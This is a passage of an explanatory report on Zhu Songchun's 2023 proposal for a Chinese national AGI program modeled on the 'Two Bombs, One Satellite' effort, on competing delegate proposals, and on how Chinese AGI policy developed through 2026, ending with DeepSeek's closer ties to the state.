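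His call for several routes to AGI fits less obviously with a single national program. His best argument for combining them is about money. He told Tencent that investors prefer projects they can package and sell quickly, so research that needs five or ten years is underfunded. If companies are already paying for language models, the state could pay for the approaches they neglect. He also complained to Yuan Yuan that the "Battle of the Hundred Models", the rush of Chinese companies into language models in 2023, had produced mostly imitations. A national program could discourage such duplication.

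The difficulty is that Zhu already favors one path. In the interview where he said that AGI has no single path, he also said that China must make sure its research directions are correct, by pursuing "small data, big tasks" and value-driven agents. The introduction to the translation lists modeling human cognition, better algorithms and small data as examples of the paths he has in mind, and all three are close to what BIGAI does. The program could neglect language models if Zhu's allies ran it, or BIGAI's work if the language-model companies did.

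Local governments already support some variety in AI research without a national program. Beijing's city government pays for BIGAI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan that combines large models with agents that learn from their surroundings. The project grew out of a 2021 partnership between the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone, and its backers plan to extend it across the country.

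## How the proposal was received and what Chinese policy did next

### Rival proposals in 2023

Several delegates to the March 2023 session proposed plans for catching up with ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's roundup includes three proposals that competed with Zhu's for attention, and all three were easier for a government to act on.

When Zhou Hongyi proposed a Chinese version of the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership, he also asked the state to support several national open-source projects so that outside developers could help improve the models.

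Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the partly state-owned speech-recognition company iFlytek, proposed a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train large models. A national data platform would supply the training material. He wanted the models to run on Chinese hardware and operating systems.

Kou Gang, a professor at a finance university, had the most detailed plan. He argued that China had plenty of computing power but used it badly, because demand rose and fell at different times in different regions, the supercomputing centers ran incompatible systems, and small companies could not afford to use them. Kou proposed linking the centers by dedicated lines into one national network, with a single login and pay-as-you-go prices. He also wanted the government to open some of its data to approved companies and universities. He named the two ministries that should lead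 the work and the science foundation that should help pay for the datasets, details missing from the reports of Zhu's proposal.

Officials could start on Liu's or Kou's plan without first deciding what AGI is. But shared computers and huge datasets mainly help people who train large language models, so these plans offered little to Zhu's "small data" research.

### Foreign reactions and the missing reply

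ChinaTalk led its roundup with Zhu and took the headline from his comparison with the weapons program. It introduced him as a scientist who thought the party should go "all-in" on AGI, a stronger position than any in the translated remarks. Jordan Schneider, the newsletter's editor, added in brackets that "AI racing dynamics" would continue as long as the United States and China were locked in strategic competition, so he evidently saw the proposal as a product of that rivalry. The proposal could also feed the rivalry, since the House committee later quoted Zhu's remarks as evidence that his research was dangerous. ChinaTalk's passage on Zhu also appeared on LessWrong, where many people who worry about advanced AI would have seen it.

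One ChinaTalk reader found it "quite worrisome" that the plans did not mention AI safety. That criticism was a little unfair to Kou, who had asked for legal red lines, and to Qi Xiangdong, the head of a cybersecurity company, who warned that ChatGPT could turn people who cannot code into hackers. But nobody in the roundup discussed the danger of losing control of an advanced system. Lian Yuming, another CPPCC member, said people did not need to worry about AI replacing humans.

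If the CPPCC filed Zhu's proposal, a government or party body had to answer it. No answer or record of who handled the proposal has turned up in public. Some offices publish their replies. In *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025), the Pudong New Area Science, Technology and Economic Commission answered a local proposal on large AI models, marked it "resolved or adopted" and described the computing centers that the Shanghai district was building. A similar reply to Zhu would show which parts of his request the government took seriously.

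The science minister, Wang Zhigang, discussed ChatGPT with reporters on March 5, the day after the CPPCC session opened, but he was not responding to Zhu. He also told them that basic research often has no clear route, uncertain methods and a high failure rate, according to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023), a description that also fits AGI research.

### AGI enters official language

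A few weeks later, in the spring of 2023, the party's Politburo called for the development of AGI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had not used the term before, according to *An anon asks the question*, a debate-style article ChinaTalk published in 2025 about whether China is racing toward AGI. No public document connects the Politburo's statement with Zhu's proposal, and ChatGPT had already made AGI widely discussed. The leaders may not have meant human-level AI, since a People's Daily commentary on the meeting, published a couple of months later, explained the Chinese term as AI that can do multiple tasks.

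The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then invited organizations to compete for research tasks in four fields: AGI, the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. China Electronics News (2024) counted 52 tasks. The AGI projects included data centers with 1,024 graphics processors, according to ChinaTalk, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. The ministry is unlikely to have regarded AGI as the new atomic bomb, since it made AGI only one of four fields in a program that also covered the metaverse.

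Local governments were more ambitious. In May 2023 the city of Beijing announced that it would pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets and explore "new paths" to AGI. These included brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting through a robot or a simulated body. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a contest with more than 300 teams, offering subsidies to winners who set up in the province. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes both initiatives in its October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Beijing's measures combined the shared resources that Liu and Kou wanted with the kind of research Zhu favors, but each city or province was acting for itself.

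### AI+ and the 2024 session

In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang used the Government Work Report, his annual statement of priorities, to announce the AI+ Initiative, the government's main AI policy, which aimed to spread AI through industry and public services. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the report did not specifically mention AGI, large models or fundamental AI research. Later that month the vice science minister, Wu Zhaohui, said that AI+ was meant to solve problems of application and industrialization, according to a China Development Research Foundation summary of his speech. According to a newspaper report from the same day, which CSET cites, Wu also urged China to explore several paths to AGI.

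Most delegates followed the premier. Yu found that they regarded AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation. Zhou Hongyi now described 2024 as "year zero" for AI applications and said China needed more time to catch up on the underlying models. Qian Feng, an engineering professor, called AI merely a tool and wanted policymakers to start with what factories need.

Liu Qingfeng took the opposite view and asked for a national AGI plan. It would cover algorithms, computing power, data and open-source platforms. It would also fund special research projects on the ethics of AGI, which the surviving excerpts of Zhu's proposal don't mention. Liu thought the model from his company, iFlytek, could equal GPT-4 within six months, that GPT-5 might then put China more than a year behind, and that a well-organized effort could close the gap in one to two years. He had a product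 to promote, but the government could at least check his forecasts.

Zhang Yunquan, the computing researcher who revived the comparison with "Two Bombs, One Satellite", worried that Chinese companies were wasting computing power by building on foreign open-source models and duplicating each other's work, which left too little for any one project. He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams, as it had in the 1960s, to build "sovereign-level" foundation models. These are large general models that a country can produce with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Zhu, by contrast, rejects such models as a route to AGI.

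Around the session, the premier visited the search company Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from Zhu's similarly named institute, BIGAI. The head of China's economic planning agency visited both, as well as the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu. All four develop large models. AI Safety in China lists no visit to BIGAI.

### State support for Zhu's own work

Zhu's institute still received state support. In 2023 the science ministry approved a national key laboratory for general AI, which BIGAI and Peking University run jointly, with Zhu as director. The education ministry backed a doctoral program in which each student has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI. BIGAI's brochure lists the laboratory and the program, along with the "national model worker" title that the party leadership and the State Council gave Zhu in 2025.

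The brochure also highlights a mention of Tong Tong in a Beijing government work report, which it dates to 2024 in one place and 2025 in others. Mayor Yin Yong delivered the report on January 14, 2025. In his review of 2024, he listed Tong Tong's release alongside a new brain-computer interface and the city's 105 registered large models.

None of this shows that the 2023 proposal succeeded. BIGAI had state backing from the start, and the brochure mentions Zhu's CPPCC seat but doesn't attribute any of the later support to his proposal. A laboratory and a doctoral program are normal ways for a state to support a prominent scientist, and they fall well short of the national clusters he asked for.

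Zhu's largest project outside Beijing started before the proposal. In November 2022, Peking University set up an AI institute in Wuhan, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual city of AI agents where officials could test policies and look for early signs of trouble. According to CSET, Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024, and a BIGAI colleague later described a simulated society of millions. CSET cites a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passage it quotes is about realistic simulations with many agents and does not name the Wuhan project.

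BIGAI has meanwhile taken on many projects that fit AI+. Its brochure lists uses in more than 20 industries, including a lesson-planning system in over 100 schools and a system that uses sound to monitor for aluminum leaks at six metal-processing companies. This work may bring in money and data, but it is very different from the national program Zhu proposed.

### Does China have a national AGI program?

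The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is a top priority in China's increasingly centralized planning system. It traces the goal to the 2017 national AI plan, which included theory and mathematical models for general AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI research. Local governments then experimented with AGI policies, and in August 2025 the State Council issued a detailed AI+ plan with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown sees applications and AGI research as parts of the same strategy, with applications bringing growth and political support and research giving China control of the technology.

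This account relies heavily on documents that do not mention AGI. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018. It also treats the AI agents and foundation models in the 2025 plan as "applied AGI", a standard that almost any ambitious AI policy would meet. Jamestown says that China's pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", and in effect argues that AGI has a place in ordinary industrial planning, which is quite different from Zhu's proposal.

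ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the better case, especially on government policy. It says Xi talks about mobilization in the style of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" only "in the abstract" and has not applied the idea to AGI. The spending supports this. An earlier state AI "megaproject" spent $300 million on dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, but the money also covers fields such as robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, spread across many small clusters, some of them underused.

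The Believer replies that American export controls keep China from building larger clusters, and that Alibaba has promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, with AGI as its ultimate goal. The point about chips is reasonable, but Alibaba is spending its own money. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is the official best placed to run a national program, because he leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, today's nearest equivalent to Zhou Enlai's commission. He has said that China will not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have been trying to reassure foreigners, as the Believer suspects, but the statement would be unusual for someone leading a crash program.

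The debate dates from early 2025, and ChinaTalk warned that the situation could change. That April, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, which specialists discussed in DigiChina's *Forum*. Helen Toner of CSET observed that the official account mentions neither AGI nor large language models. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Xi was still committed to the "new whole-of-nation" approach but expected to compete through AI adoption. Since ChatGPT, she wrote, the government had improved access to computing power and data instead of backing "handpicked AGI champions". Liu and Kou had wanted a similar policy in 2023.

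At the session, Xi did call for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. Chips are probably the best modern parallel to the weapons program, because foreign governments are restricting the supply, the Chinese state is paying heavily for a domestic replacement, and engineers can test whether a chip works. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies.

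The AI+ plan is easy to measure in a different way. According to Arcesati, it aims for 70 percent use of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though she reads these figures more as signals to officials and companies than as strict targets. The January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing is more specific, with targets that officials can count and report progress on. By 2027, it aims to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications.

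AGI returned to national policy in March 2026, when the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), this was the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. If so, the August 2025 plan on which Jamestown relies does not use the term. The new wording specifies no date or method, and most of the plan's AI content repeats AI+. The plan also calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

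CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a better challenge to the skeptics. It argues that Chinese policymakers see no conflict between useful applications and AGI. Factory robots generate revenue while collecting data about the physical world, which may help researchers build more general systems. If this is right, policies that promote factory robots can also serve as AGI policy. The premier named embodied AI as a priority in his 2025 work report, and the city of Beijing plans to deploy some 10,000 robots. A national guide to grading embodied systems has AGI as its highest level.

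But a government might want 10,000 robots because robots are useful. Hannas and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI rather than just produce better robots. Their evidence does suggest that the state has moved closer to Zhu's ideas about how to build AGI than to his ideas about how to organize the work. But Zhu was not alone in his ideas about how to build it. Andrew Yao, an influential computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, was calling embodied AGI the next step after language models in July 2023.

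Public evidence shows that China has an official interest in AGI and a great deal of related research, but no AGI program like the one that built the bomb. No known body is in charge of reaching AGI, and there is no separate budget or deadline. A secret program is possible, since the bomb program was secret too, but one that depended on large language models would be harder to hide because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips that Chinese companies also want.

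### Xi's 2026 speech and the rise of DeepSeek

In July 2026 Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. Writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, Arcesati said it contained his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically, though she was not sure he meant this in the way AI safety researchers do. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, noted that he also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Chinese companies can therefore still publish powerful models for anyone to download, which no government would allow with bomb designs. Schaefer expects stricter testing and tighter rules on what they can release. Arcesati also mentions media reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Such limits would be a sign that the government had begun to treat AI more like a strategic weapon.

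The state has also moved closer to one AGI company, DeepSeek. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state will guarantee its future. DeepSeek now looks more like a national champion than anything Loke saw in April 2025. Even so, Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

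AGI has also become a marketing term. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone asking whether China is serious about AGI to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's destination, and Zhu has devoted an institute to it, but they disagree about how to achieve it. If the state ever chooses one of them to lead a national program, DeepSeek now looks like the more likely choice.
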